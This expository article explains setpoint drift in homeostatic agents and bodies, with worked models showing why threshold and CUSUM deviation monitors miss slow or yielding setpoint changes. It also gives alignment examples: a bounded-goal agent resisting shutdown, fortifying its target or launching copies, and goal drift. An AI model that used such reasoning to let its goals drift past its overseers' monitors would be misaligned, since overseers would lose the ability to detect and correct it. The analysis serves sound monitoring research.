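# Setpoint drift and anticipatory regulation: how an agent's goals can change while its drives stay balanced

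## Setpoints, drives and the monitor that watches for deviation

A setpoint is the value towards which a control system steers a quantity. For example, when a household thermostat is set to 20 °C and its sensor reads 18 °C, the two-degree difference switches the heating on until the sensor reads 20 °C. Living bodies keep temperature, blood sugar and water near target values in a comparable way, which physiologists call homeostasis. Some researchers build artificial agents on the same principle, giving them internal needs with target values. The agents learn to act so that these needs stay met.

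Such a system can fail in two places. The boiler can break, leaving the room cold while the dial still points to 20 °C, or the dial can move. If the dial slips to 17 °C, the room cools until the sensor matches it again. The thermostat then detects no fault, although the room is three degrees colder than the people in it intended. Setpoint drift is a lasting change of this second kind that nobody outside the system ordered. It matters most in agents that can change their own setpoints.

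Suppose a simulated animal stores energy on a scale from 0 to 1 and steers towards 0.7, the baseline setpoint of the simulated agents in *[Social] Allostasis* (2025). The stored energy is the regulated variable, $x$, and the value the animal is currently steering towards is the setpoint, $s$. The difference between them is the internal error, $e = s - x$. The drive is the pressure to act that this error produces, such as hunger when energy is low.

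Two further quantities depend on history. The original target, $s_0$, is the setpoint that the animal had, or that its designers intended, when monitoring began. The target gap, $g = s_0 - x$, is the distance from the animal's present state to that original target. Adding and subtracting $s$ gives

$$g = (s_0 - s) + e.$$

So the target gap is the distance the setpoint has moved plus the internal error. As long as the setpoint stays put, gap and error are the same number, and an observer can track either. Once it moves, they come apart:

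| | Fed animal | Hungry animal | Animal with a moved setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, $x$ | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Setpoint, $s$ | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Original target, $s_0$ | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Internal error, $e$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Target gap, $g$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The last two animals have equally little energy and sit equally far from the original target. Only one of them is hungry.

### Drive as distance from the setpoint

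To build an agent driven by hunger, a designer has to represent hunger as a number. The usual method builds on Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, which dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s and held that animals act to reduce their drives. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) gave that idea a mathematical form and combined it with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The designer usually decides what counts as reward in reinforcement learning, but Keramati and Gutkin derive it from the state of the body.

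They write the animal's internal state at time $t$ as a list of variables $h_{1,t}, \dots, h_{N,t}$, each with a setpoint $h_i^*$, and define drive as a distance from the setpoints:

$$D_t = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}.$$

The reward for an action is the amount by which it lowers the drive, $r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$. With $m = n = 2$ the drive is ordinary straight-line distance, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) note in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field. (The 2014 paper attaches the word "Euclidian" to $m = n = 1$, which actually gives the plain sum of the differences.)

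An animal might have two needs, energy with a setpoint of 0.7 and water with a setpoint of 0.6. If it has 0.4 of energy and 0.2 of water, it is 0.3 short of energy and 0.4 short of water, and its drive is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$. A meal that supplies 0.3 of energy removes the energy shortfall and leaves a drive of 0.4, for a reward of 0.1. A drink that supplies 0.4 of water leaves a drive of 0.3, for a reward of 0.2, so the animal does better to drink first. If it were not thirsty, the same meal would give a reward of 0.3, so thirst makes food less rewarding. A meal twice as large would give no reward, because it would raise energy to 1.0, which is as far above the setpoint as the animal started below it.

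The exponents matter because a meal is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, and straight-line distance does not capture this. With a single need, it gives a meal of 0.1 a reward of 0.1 whether the animal is slightly hungry or starving. Keramati and Gutkin therefore choose $n > m > 1$. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive for a single need is the square of the shortfall, so the same meal gives a reward of 0.03 at a shortfall of 0.2 and 0.07 at a shortfall of 0.4.

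Their main result is that an agent that seeks this reward thereby seeks stability. A short piece of algebra shows why. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, a number that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted rewards add up to

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1} = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\big(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-2} D_{T-1}\big) - \gamma^{T-1} D_T.$$

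The agent cannot change the first term, the drive at the start, so it can increase its total reward only by bringing its drive down early and keeping it low. Discounting is essential here. With $\gamma = 1$ the middle term vanishes and only the first and last states count, so an agent could pass through dangerous deprivation in between without reducing its total reward.

The same algebra shows that no behaviour can produce a reward greater than $D_0$, because drive is never negative.

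### Why some alignment writers favour goals of this kind

That ceiling appeals to some writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. They worry about an agent that maximises one quantity without limit. In the standard thought experiment, a machine built to make paperclips never has enough steel, because one more paperclip always counts as an improvement. An agent with a homeostatic target of 100 paperclips is finished at 100, because a 101st would be as much an error as a missing one. If the agent has several targets and is penalised for the square of each error, the largest shortfall becomes the most urgent, so the agent no longer benefits from pushing one need to an extreme while others go unmet. When all the needs are near their targets, the agent can rest. Supporters add that an agent with so little left to gain has less reason to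 resist being switched off.

Critics point out that an agent can also put unlimited effort into meeting a target. If its only goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, it can always make the count slightly more likely to be right by fortifying the bin, or by launching a tireless copy of itself to do so. Supporters reply that such projects use up resources and disturb the agent's other needs, and that homeostasis is one necessary property among several. That reply seems fair, but it relies on the other needs being well chosen. The case for homeostasis also assumes that the targets stay where the designers put them, since a feedback loop pulls an agent towards whatever its setpoint is at the time.

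The assumption matters even more where homeostasis is meant to cure drift. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) classes goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the objective it was given, as a structural failure of alignment, because an agent whose representation of its goal shifts over a long task misbehaves even if its underlying values were right. Its remedy is a two-level homeostatic architecture, in which an outer loop restructures the goals that the inner loop pursues. But the outer loop also regulates towards a reference, and that reference could move.

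### A simple deviation monitor

If an agent's needs have targets, a need that stays far from its target seems to indicate a fault. Medicine has long reasoned this way. In his chapter for Schulkin (2004), *Allostasis, Homeostasis, and the Costs of Physiological Adaptation*, the neuroscientist Peter Sterling observes that physicians who find a value away from its setpoint infer that an internal mechanism is broken and prescribe a drug to push the value back. Designers of artificial agents have adopted the same inference. In *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), the regulated variables include energy, heat and motor strain. Each has a preferred range, and together they represent the machine's operational integrity. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) computes an agent's "discomfort" from its squared distance to the setpoint and treats this discomfort as a sign of error in the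 agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. More discomfort makes the agent learn faster until it has corrected the policy.

The inference is often good. An agent that goes hungry for a long time has probably lost its food supply, lost its ability to reach food, or learned a bad policy. All three deserve attention, and monitoring hunger detects them without anyone knowing in advance which to look for.

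A deviation monitor turns this into a rule by raising an alarm when the size of the internal error has stayed above a threshold, $\theta$, for at least $\tau$ steps in a row. For the simulated animal, let $\theta$ be 0.1 and $\tau$ be 50 steps. Before each meal, the animal's energy dips to 0.55 for a dozen steps. The error passes the threshold, but the animal eats long before the 50 steps are up, so no alarm sounds. If the food is removed and energy falls by 0.002 a step, the error reaches 0.1 after 50 steps and the alarm sounds about 50 steps later, with energy at about 0.5. A shorter duration would give earlier warning but more false alarms before meals, while a longer one would leave the animal closer to starvation when the alarm sounded.

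The rule uses internal error because that is usually the available signal. The agent in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021), for example, receives only the differences between its internal variables and their setpoints. It can register hunger, but not the actual or ideal amount of food in its body. A monitor that uses the same signal has the same limits. In the table above, it would raise an alarm for the hungry animal but not for the animal whose setpoint had moved, though both are at 0.5.

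*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, late 2026) gives a first measure of how badly a low drive can mislead, in a case where the setpoints never moved. Metoyer trained agents in a small grid world to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents earned reward for the task and for relieving three needs that grew at every step: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Some agents had an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without that action and in 2 of 80 with it.

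The agents that failed the task still had low drive, averaging between 0.018 and 0.043, against 0.75 at the start of each episode. They would have earned more by succeeding, since by the ceiling described above a failed episode could earn at most 0.75, while the best successful routes earned at least 1.46. The learning algorithm never got as far as learning the task, and the agents' choices stayed close to random. In the one configuration where Metoyer tried it, a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset restored success in all 20 runs.

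A monitor that watched only drives would have had trouble telling success from failure. Metoyer's logged rewards imply that the average drive at the end of an episode was 0.01 to 0.04 for the agents with the reset, which failed, and 0.01 to 0.19 in the settings without it where every run succeeded. If anything, the successful agents had slightly higher drives.

### Allostasis

Metoyer's agents needed a special action to quiet their drives, but living bodies can do this through ordinary regulation.

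In the nineteenth century Claude Bernard argued that the body's mechanisms exist to keep its internal environment stable, and in 1929 Walter Cannon named the process homeostasis. Sterling recalls in Schulkin's volume that he began to doubt the standard version of homeostasis after canvassing door to door in Black neighbourhoods of Cleveland in the mid-1960s, when he noticed how many of the people who answered had the sagging face and limp that follow a stroke. Around 1970 he found that Joseph Eyer, another biologist and activist, had assembled evidence that stroke, heart disease and high blood pressure go along with migration, unemployment and other kinds of social disruption. The patients had no obviously broken part, and the two men came to think that the brain was adjusting the body to the demands it expected, which for these people never let up.

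Sterling and Eyer's *Allostasis* (1988) introduced the term allostasis, "stability through change", to stress that the body's parameters vary and that their variation anticipates demand. Sterling's *Allostasis* (2012) restated the case, with efficiency as the main argument. Correcting errors after they occur is wasteful. A brain that predicts needs and prepares for them makes fewer and smaller errors, and it can remember the ones it does make. For example, an animal that moves somewhere warmer before it cools doesn't have to use energy to warm up again.

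How new this was is debatable. Ramsay and Woods (2014), in *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation*, point out that Cannon never required a fixed setpoint. He chose "homeo", meaning similar, over "homo", meaning same, to allow for variation. Biologists later borrowed the rigid setpoint from engineering. Cannon did leave out learned anticipation, but many physiologists have since added it to homeostasis. Others use "allostasis" to mean something else, such as regulation that wears the body down. Some researchers doubt that bodies literally have setpoints.

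Sterling and Eyer's two points are separable, which matters more for monitoring than the label does. In *Rheostasis*, Mrosovsky (1990) called the first rheostasis, meaning a change in the level that a body defends, whatever the cause. He used the engineering term feedforward for the second. A feedforward sensor responds to a disturbance that is about to affect the regulated variable, whereas a feedback sensor responds to the variable itself. An example of feedforward is the pin-tailed sandgrouse of Morocco, which fly out to find water in the cool early part of the day, before the heat would make them thirsty. This doesn't require a new setpoint. Yoshida and colleagues make the same distinction for artificial agents. In their model, an agent with fixed setpoints can learn to act ahead of a disturbance and so appear allostatic, while a changing setpoint is a further extension.

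The two features can also work together. Keramati and Gutkin describe a model in which a forecast demand shifts the setpoint, immediately creating an error that prompts the body to act before the demand arrives. A deviation monitor might then sound briefly even though the animal was preparing sensibly. The monitor's failure to sound is a more serious problem, and the two features cause it in different ways.

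A movable setpoint makes this comparison unreliable. The monitor subtracts the animal's state from its current setpoint, so if both have settled at 0.5, the result is zero even though the target gap is still 0.2. Anyone with a record of the original target and a measurement of the animal's energy would find the change immediately.

That method cannot detect anticipatory control, in which an agent acts on a forecast disturbance before any internal error appears. Suppose the animal expects food to grow scarce and starts foraging for six hours a day instead of two. When the shortage comes, its energy and setpoint both stay at 0.7, so the error and the target gap are both zero. Only the effort it takes to keep its energy there has changed, and neither number measures effort. If the shortage never comes, the readings look the same and the animal still forages for six hours a day.

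So if a monitor has signalled no deviation for a month, the animal may be resting at its original target, it may have settled for a lower one, or it may be working constantly to keep its state from changing. What, if anything, can we infer from the lack of a signal?

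## Why the error stays near zero while the setpoint moves

After a month without alarms, an observer can infer that the animal's energy has stayed close to its setpoint. Nothing follows about where the setpoint is. The reason takes one line of algebra. Add any amount $c$ to both the setpoint and the energy, and the error is unchanged:

$$(s + c) - (x + c) = s - x = e.$$

If two animals have settled at setpoints of 0.7 and 0.4, and their errors match at every later step, any calculation on those errors gives the same answer for both. This is true whether the monitor compares the error with a threshold, averages it over a year or feeds it into a neural network. The monitor needs another measurement to tell the two animals apart.

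Engineers who protect industrial plants from sabotage face the same difficulty. In *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chamanbaz, Dabbene and Bouffanais (2019) present a method for detecting an attacker who feeds false data into a control system, and test the method on a simulated pair of liquid tanks. They assume that the attacker can alter the controller's commands or its sensor readings, but not both at once. An attacker who understood the plant and could alter both could use each change to hide the other. An agent that adjusts its own setpoint and regulates its own state similarly controls both of the quantities whose difference is the error.

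The algebra compares two animals that have already settled. It doesn't explain how one animal could get from 0.7 to 0.4 without an alarm on the way, because a gap opens between the setpoint and the energy if the setpoint moves first. The size of that gap depends on how fast the setpoint moves.

### A slow, steady drift

Suppose the simulated animal corrects a fixed fraction of its error at each step while its setpoint drifts at a constant speed. With a prime for the change per step,

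$$x' = k(s - x), \qquad s' = r.$$

Here $k$ is the rate of correction and $r$ is the speed of the drift. The model and its rates are invented for illustration. Smooth recovery stands in for separate meals, and the animal automatically replaces whatever energy it burns. The error then changes by

$$e' = s' - x' = r - ke.$$

The drift widens the error, and a wider error makes the animal correct harder. The two effects balance when $e = r/k$.

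Suppose $k$ is 0.1, so that the animal removes a tenth of its error at each step, and the setpoint falls by 0.0005 a step. The size of the error settles at 0.005. Over 1,000 steps the setpoint falls from 0.7 to 0.2, and the energy follows it down. Because the energy lags behind the setpoint, it stays slightly above it (both $r$ and $e$ are negative), so the animal loses most of its reserves without ever being hungry.

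Control engineers call this gap the steady-state tracking error. LibreTexts' *Steady-State Error Improvement*, a chapter of an open engineering textbook, derives it for feedback loops that contain an integrator, a part that adds up its input over time, as the animal's energy store does. Such a loop reaches a fixed target with no error and follows a steadily moving target with a constant error that shrinks as the loop's gain rises. Doubling $k$ to 0.2 would halve the animal's error to 0.0025, and by the textbook's formula, a second integrator would bring it to zero for a target moving at any constant speed. Engineers want this error to be small because they usually move the target on purpose, but when the target moves unintentionally, a small error hides the drift.

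An alarm set at an error of 0.05, half the threshold in the earlier example, can go off only if the setpoint moves by at least $k \times 0.05 = 0.005$ a step. It misses any slower drift, however long the drift lasts. A setpoint moving at just under 0.005 a step would go from 0.7 to 0.2 in little more than 100 steps without triggering the alarm.

A faster drift can also move the setpoint far before an alarm sounds if the monitor waits for the error to persist. At 0.01 a step, the error passes 0.05 after about 7 steps. If the monitor then waits 50 steps, the alarm sounds at step 57, when the setpoint has fallen by 0.57. If no alarm has sounded, we can therefore put a limit on how fast the setpoint has been moving, but not on how far it has moved.

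Lowering the threshold to 0.004 would catch the slow drift, but it would also catch any harmless offset of the same size. For example, an animal that burned 0.0005 of energy per step and made no allowance for the loss would settle 0.005 below a fixed setpoint.

*Enactive Drift Regulation and the Emergence Machine* (2026) gives a verbal argument that a system can drift structurally while its short-term error stays minimal, so a trigger that depends on error reacts late. It proposes looking instead for a loss of coherence in how the system organises its behaviour. That would not help with this animal, because at 0.2 its hunger, eating and setpoint still work together well.

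### A setpoint that yields to the state

Regulation can itself cause drift if a shortfall pulls the setpoint down. In a newspaper column, Meadows (1991) called this pattern "drift to low performance". People act when they sense a gap between their goal and their present state, she wrote, but the gap can also close because the goal slips. Her own target for a run had gone from six miles to four, then two, then none. A US federal deficit of $100 billion had once seemed shameful enough to bring down an administration, but by 1991 a deficit of over $300 billion drew little comment.

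The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes*, a primer on recurring patterns in organisations, explains why organisations often lower a goal instead of acting to meet it. Corrective action takes time, effort and money, works only after a delay and may fail. Lowering the goal closes the gap at once and removes the pressure to act.

In the model, this takes one change. The setpoint now moves towards the energy at a rate $h$:

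$$x' = k(s - x), \qquad s' = -h(s - x).$$

Both movements close the gap, so the error fades at the combined rate $k + h$. Suppose a shock, such as a storm that keeps the animal from feeding, lowers its energy by $D$. The animal makes up a share $k/(k+h)$ of the loss by eating. The setpoint comes down to meet it for the rest. Both end up lower than before by

$$\frac{hD}{k+h}.$$

With $k = 0.09$, $h = 0.01$ and $D = 0.2$, the shock drops the energy from 0.7 to 0.5. The energy then climbs to 0.68 while the setpoint falls from 0.7 to 0.68, a shift of 0.02. Twenty such shocks, far enough apart for each error to fade, lower the setpoint from 0.7 to 0.3. They remove 4.0 of energy in total, and the animal eats back 3.6.

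After each shock, the error shrinks as it would in an ordinary recovery. It starts at 0.2, drops below 0.05 after about 14 steps and is almost gone after 50, so a monitor that waits 50 steps before raising an alarm never raises one. A monitor with no waiting period would raise an alarm at every shock, but it would do the same for a healthy animal. An animal with a fixed setpoint and a correction rate of 0.1 would produce exactly the same errors, because the drifting animal's correction rate and setpoint drift rate add up to the same total ($0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1$). After twenty shocks, the animal with the fixed setpoint is back at 0.7, while the drifting one is at 0.3.

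The drift depends on most shocks being in the same direction. A windfall that raised the energy by 0.2 would raise the setpoint by 0.02, so equal numbers of gains and losses would cancel. If gains and losses were random and equally likely, the setpoint would typically be about 0.09 from its starting point after twenty shocks.

In *A Comprehensive Model of Goal Dynamics in Organizations*, Barlas and Yasarcan (2007) simulated a closely related process in an organisation that starts a training programme to raise its performance. The managers declare a goal, but the staff pursue an implicit goal of their own, which starts at the declared level and then moves towards the average of past performance. Because the staff can improve only gradually, that average is still far below the declared goal when it begins to influence them. The implicit goal erodes, performance follows it and the programme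 fails.

How the goal erodes depends on how quickly the staff form their view of what is normal. If they form it slowly, poor early results lower the average for so long that the implicit goal can fall below current performance. If they form it quickly, the erosion is milder, and the goal and performance move toward each other, as in the two-equation model above.

### A pull back to the baseline

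Meadows's remedy was to hold goals absolute, which in the model means setting $h$ to zero. That stops the erosion, but it also removes the flexibility that makes allostasis useful. As The Systems Thinker allows, lowering a goal is sometimes wise, because the goal was mistaken or circumstances have changed, and the hard part is telling such an adjustment from erosion. A compromise is to let the setpoint yield but draw it back towards its original value at a rate $b$:

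$$s' = -h(s - x) + b(s_0 - s).$$

The simulated agents in *[Social] Allostasis* have a pull of this kind, with a rate of 0.001 a step.

With that rate, the example animal recovers fully from a single shock, but half of the lost 0.02 takes about 770 steps to return. If another shock comes sooner, it adds to what is left of the last one. When shocks arrive every $P$ steps, the setpoint stops falling once the recovery between shocks matches the damage from each. Its average distance below the baseline is then

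$$\frac{hD}{kbP}.$$

This distance is only 0.02 when a shock comes every 1,000 steps. With a shock every 100 steps it is 0.22, so the setpoint hovers around 0.48, and with one every 50 steps it is 0.44, so the setpoint ends up around 0.26. The pull limits how far the setpoint drifts down, but in a harsh enough environment the setpoint still settles at a very low value.

The pull also limits a steady drift, to a distance of $r/b$. With a drift of $r = 0.0005$ per step and a pull of $b = 0.001$, the limit is 0.5. The setpoint still approaches 0.2, but it now takes about 3,000 steps to get most of the way. As the setpoint slows, the small tracking error disappears, leaving a target gap of 0.5. A pull ten times as strong would limit the shift to 0.05, but it would undo useful adjustments as strongly as harmful ones.

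Barlas and Yasarcan get a similar recovery when the staff in their model give some weight to the declared goal. With a weight of one half, the implicit goal erodes considerably and then recovers fully. Any weight above zero would eventually do this, because once performance stops changing it equals its own past average, and the system can then settle only at the declared goal. Barlas and Yasarcan consider this a weakness of the model. Real people have deadlines, and if they come to believe that the declared goal is out of reach, their own goal may keep eroding.

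A pull therefore helps only while the agent keeps responding to its baseline and the baseline stays fixed. If the stored value of $s_0$ drifts, the pull moves the setpoint toward the new value.

### What the accumulated error records

A yielding setpoint does leave one trace. Without a pull, it moves only in response to error, so its total movement is

$$s(t) - s_0 = -h \times (\text{the sum of all signed errors so far}).$$

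In the example, the errors after each shock add up to $D/(k+h) = 2$. After twenty shocks the sum is 40, and $0.01 \times 40 = 0.4$, which is exactly how far the setpoint has fallen. A monitor that kept a running total of all the errors since the start could calculate the current setpoint without observing it.

However, the monitor would need to know $h$, because the healthy animal with a correction rate of 0.1 also accumulates an error of 40, even though its setpoint has not moved. Small measurement faults also add up. If the monitor reads every error as 0.001 too high, the total after 40,000 steps is too high by 40, as much as twenty shocks would add. If the setpoint is also pulled towards its baseline, it will have partly recovered from older errors, so the monitor would have to discount past errors at exactly the rate $b$ to get the right answer.

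The formula also fails when something other than error moves the setpoint. The steady fall of 0.0005 a step leaves an error of about −0.005, which adds up to about −5 over 1,000 steps. A monitor designed for a yielding setpoint with $h = 0.01$ would calculate that the setpoint had risen by 0.05, when it had fallen by 0.5.

If the setpoint were known to be drifting by itself, the monitor could multiply the total by $k$ instead. The animal's corrections moved its energy by $0.1 \times (-5) = -0.5$, which is the right answer. But this works only if nothing else has moved the energy. Suppose a food shortage drains the animal's energy by 0.0005 a step while its setpoint falls at the same speed. The error and its total then stay at zero, so the animal corrects nothing, although energy and setpoint have both fallen by 0.5 after 1,000 steps. The result would be the same if the animal forecast the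 fall in its setpoint and lowered its energy at the same rate. In either case, giving the monitor more memory doesn't help, because every past error is zero.

### Why a CUSUM detector loses the record

Statisticians have long kept running totals to find small changes. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, for industrial quality control. Bourazas, in lecture slides on process control, explains its advantage over charts that judge each observation alone: those discard recent history, whereas a small shift that persists becomes visible once the evidence adds up. For a shortfall in the animal's energy, the rule is

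$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + e_t - a),$$

with an alarm when $C_t$ passes a threshold $\lambda$. A second total tracks errors in the opposite direction, as in the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*.

CUSUM subtracts the allowance, $a$, from the total at every step. Chamanbaz and colleagues use one because otherwise the total would keep growing even when nothing was wrong. The floor at zero stops the total from going negative during a long quiet spell, which would delay the next alarm. Both features help CUSUM catch a new change promptly, but they also erase the old errors that would show where a yielding setpoint has moved.

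With an allowance of 0.05 and a threshold of 1, an error that stayed at 0.2 after a shock would push the total past the threshold in seven steps. But the error fades, so the total peaks at 0.84 after 14 steps and returns to zero about 40 steps after the shock, leaving nothing to carry over to the next one. The twentieth peak is as high as the first, even though the setpoint has fallen by nearly 0.4 by then. A threshold of 0.8 would trigger an alarm at every shock, but again, it would also do so for the healthy animal.

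A setpoint that yields faster leaves even less evidence. In the table, only the rate of yielding changes; the correction rate stays at 0.09 and the shock at 0.2.

| Rate of yielding, $h$ | Setpoint lost per shock | Steps with error above 0.05 | Peak of the CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 14 | 0.84 |
| 0.09 | 0.10 | 7 | 0.48 |

The setpoint that yields most loses five times as much per shock as the one in the middle row, and the total reaches only slightly more than half the height.

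In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) found that software can also adapt to a change before enough evidence builds up to reveal it. They studied classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, and ran CUSUM-type detectors on the classifiers' mistakes. A change in the data should cause a run of mistakes, which then sets off an alarm. On simulated financial data, the detector caught 932 of 1,080 changes when the classifier was a single decision tree with no special mechanism for handling change. It caught none when the classifier was a group of trees that replaced its outdated members, because the mistakes stopped before the detector's running total reached the threshold. In a separate test, ordinary learning by the surviving trees accounted for 98.6% of the lost signal, while replacing trees accounted for very little.

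Larger changes could be harder to detect than moderate ones. In one set of tests, the detector caught 92% of changes that initially raised the error rate by about 33 percentage points, but only 4% of those that raised it by 50, because the classifier adapted faster to the bigger change. Using a group of trees without the adaptive mechanism brought detection on the financial data back to 913 of 1,080. However, after the most severe change in the synthetic tests, this group's accuracy was about 24 points lower than the adaptive group's.

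Unlike the classifier's error, the animal's error shrinks partly because its standard has dropped. An outside record of correct answers determines what counts as a mistake for the classifier, so when its mistakes stop, it has learned the new pattern, and only the evidence of the change is lost. A different detector in the same study, which compared recent mistakes with earlier ones instead of accumulating them, did much better, catching 1,063 of the 1,080 changes even with the adaptive group. Such a detector might well notice each of the animal's shocks, but it could not distinguish the animal that recovers to 0.7 from the one that sinks to 0.3, because their errors are the same.

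CUSUM is better at detecting the steady drift, provided the allowance is smaller than the tracking error. With an allowance of 0.001, the total for negative errors passes 1 after about 260 steps, when the setpoint has fallen by 0.13. But an allowance this small tolerates very little ordinary variation, and real error signals are rarely constant. When *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) applied CUSUM to the prediction errors of agents' learned world models, the false-positive rate was above 95% even without drift.

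### What deviation monitoring still catches

When the setpoint moves suddenly, the energy lags behind it. If the setpoint drops by 0.2 in one step and the animal corrects a tenth of its error each step, the error stays above 0.05 in size for about 14 steps. A monitor that waits ten steps detects this, but one that waits 50 does not. The shorter wait would also flag the animal in the earlier example, which ran short of energy for a dozen steps before each meal. The direction of the error separates the two cases, because the animal has too little energy before a meal and too much just after its setpoint drops. A sudden rise in the setpoint would be harder to tell from ordinary hunger, since both leave the animal with too little energy.

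Abrupt faults in machines can be detectable for the same reason. Esna Ashari and Feron (2018), in *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software*, point out that feedback weakens the effect of a fault and so makes it harder to find. Their three detection methods still detected the disturbances they introduced on a small laboratory helicopter: a sideways force, a small weight on one propeller and a heavy weight on the main arm. These methods used more information than a setpoint error provides, because they predicted the helicopter's sensor readings from the commands sent to it and compared the predictions with the real readings.

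Deviation monitoring also detects targets that the agent cannot reach, as long as the setpoint does not move. Barlas and Yasarcan note that the staff could never meet the goal if performance decayed faster than they could improve it. The animal without food in the earlier example also could not reach its target, and the alarm sounded when its energy was at about 0.5.

A yielding setpoint weakens this protection. With $h = 0.01$, the setpoint follows the energy down, so the error takes 69 steps to reach 0.1 instead of 50, and the alarm sounds when energy is at about 0.46. With $h = 0.02$, the error levels off just below 0.1, so the alarm never sounds, even though the animal runs out of energy after 350 steps.

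Conflicting drives can keep an alarm sounding in the same way. Suppose an animal must forage for six hours a day to keep its energy at the setpoint, but can spend only two hours in the cold before its temperature falls below its setpoint. Whatever it does, at least one need stays unmet, and a monitor that tracks both errors will sound the alarm if the remaining error is large enough. If the energy setpoint falls until two hours of foraging is enough, both errors go to zero. To distinguish this animal from one that never faced a conflict, an observer would have to compare its energy with the original setpoint, measure its effort, or disturb it and see where its energy level settles.

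## Shifting setpoints in the body: blood pressure and cocaine use

Physiologists have long used the last of these methods to study blood pressure. They raise or lower the pressure, record how the body responds, and infer which level it was defending. In healthy people that level changes within minutes of starting to exercise, and in some forms of high blood pressure the change lasts. Experiments on rats that take cocaine provide another example of a shifting setpoint, which the animal's own behaviour seems to raise.

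### How the baroreflex works

When a person stands up, blood pools in the legs and the pressure in the arteries falls. The baroreflex, a feedback loop through the brainstem, restores it within seconds. *Resetting of the Baroreflex Control of Sympathetic Vasomotor Activity during Natural Behaviors* (Dampney, 2017) traces the loop, which starts with nerve endings in the walls of the carotid sinus, a stretch of artery in the neck, and the aortic arch, just above the heart. When pressure rises, the walls stretch and the endings fire faster.

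These signals excite a relay in the brainstem, which excites a group of inhibitory cells. Those cells quieten the cells that drive the sympathetic nerves, which tighten the small arteries. So when the pressure rises, sympathetic activity drops, the small arteries widen, blood drains from the large arteries more easily and the pressure comes down. A separate branch runs to the heart through the vagus nerve and slows the heartbeat. When the pressure falls, these effects reverse. In a resting person, the heart accounts for the first six to eight seconds of the correction, and the arteries account for most of it after that.

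To map the reflex, researchers can raise and lower the pressure with drugs while recording nerve activity. With human volunteers they can also use a sealed collar around the neck, in which suction or pressure changes the stretch of the carotid sinus. The results fit an S-shaped curve well:

$$Y = \frac{A_1}{1 + e^{A_2(X - A_3)}} + A_4.$$

$X$ is the arterial pressure and $Y$ is the sympathetic activity. $A_4$ is the lowest level of activity, $A_1$ is the range above it, $A_2$ sets the steepness, and $A_3$ is the pressure at the middle of the curve, where the reflex responds most strongly to a change in pressure. $A_3$ is the parameter closest to a setpoint, although the pressure the body settles at also depends on how the heart and arteries respond to the nerves.

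In an example with invented values, the curve has a range of 100, a floor of zero, a steepness of 0.1 and a midpoint of 100 mmHg (millimetres of mercury, the usual unit of blood pressure). At 100 mmHg the sympathetic activity is 50. A rise to 120 mmHg reduces it to 12, which relaxes the arteries and lowers the pressure. If the midpoint moves to 130 mmHg and nothing else changes, the activity at 120 mmHg is 73, so the nerves tighten the arteries and raise the pressure. The reflex is as strong as before, but at 120 mmHg it now acts in the opposite direction.

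### High pressure that the reflex comes to defend

In 1956 McCubbin, Green and Page reported a shift of this kind in dogs with lasting high blood pressure caused by disease around the kidneys. The reflexes from the carotid sinus and the aorta had reset to the raised level. Reflexes that should have opposed the high pressure therefore seemed to help maintain it, and the researchers suggested that this resetting was an important part of how the condition persists.

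In separate work, McCubbin recorded directly from the nerves and found that the carotid reflex still worked, but at the higher pressure. That would explain why, in chronic high blood pressure, the sympathetic nerves keep tightening the arteries when a reflex with its old setpoint should have stopped them. In dogs whose pressure had only recently gone up, resetting began quite early but lagged behind the rise in pressure, as in the model of a yielding setpoint above.

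Researchers can also test whether a reflex is doing anything by removing it. *Evidence that blood pressure remains under the control* (2009), or more exactly the experiment that *Evidence that blood pressure remains under the control* (2009) describes, compared normal rats with rats that had chronic high blood pressure of kidney origin. The researchers cut the nerves from the pressure sensors in both groups:

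| | Normal rats | Rats with high blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Nerves intact | 121 mmHg | 170 mmHg |
| 2 to 5 hours after cutting | 163 mmHg | 203 mmHg |
| 24 hours after cutting | 149 mmHg | 198 mmHg |

After a day, blood pressure in both groups was 28 mmHg higher than with intact nerves, so the reflex had been lowering pressure about as much in the sick rats as in the healthy ones. If the reflex had kept its old setpoint, it should have lowered pressure much more at 170 mmHg than at 121, and removing it should have caused a larger rise in the sick rats.

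But the resetting may be incomplete. Jones (1977) studied nerve fibres from the aorta in animals with chronic high blood pressure, comparing fast fibres that have an insulating sheath with slower ones that don't. Both had reset, but the unsheathed fibres had reset less. At the animals' usual waking pressure, the unsheathed fibres fired 9.0 times a second, compared with 1.1 times in animals with normal pressure, so part of the sensory system was still signalling that the pressure was high. *Recent insights into the interactions between the baroreflex and the kidneys* reviews evidence that the baroreflex stays chronically activated in several experimental forms of high blood pressure and may continue to influence the pressure through the kidneys. Most of those experiments lasted no more than two weeks, so they do not show what happens over years.

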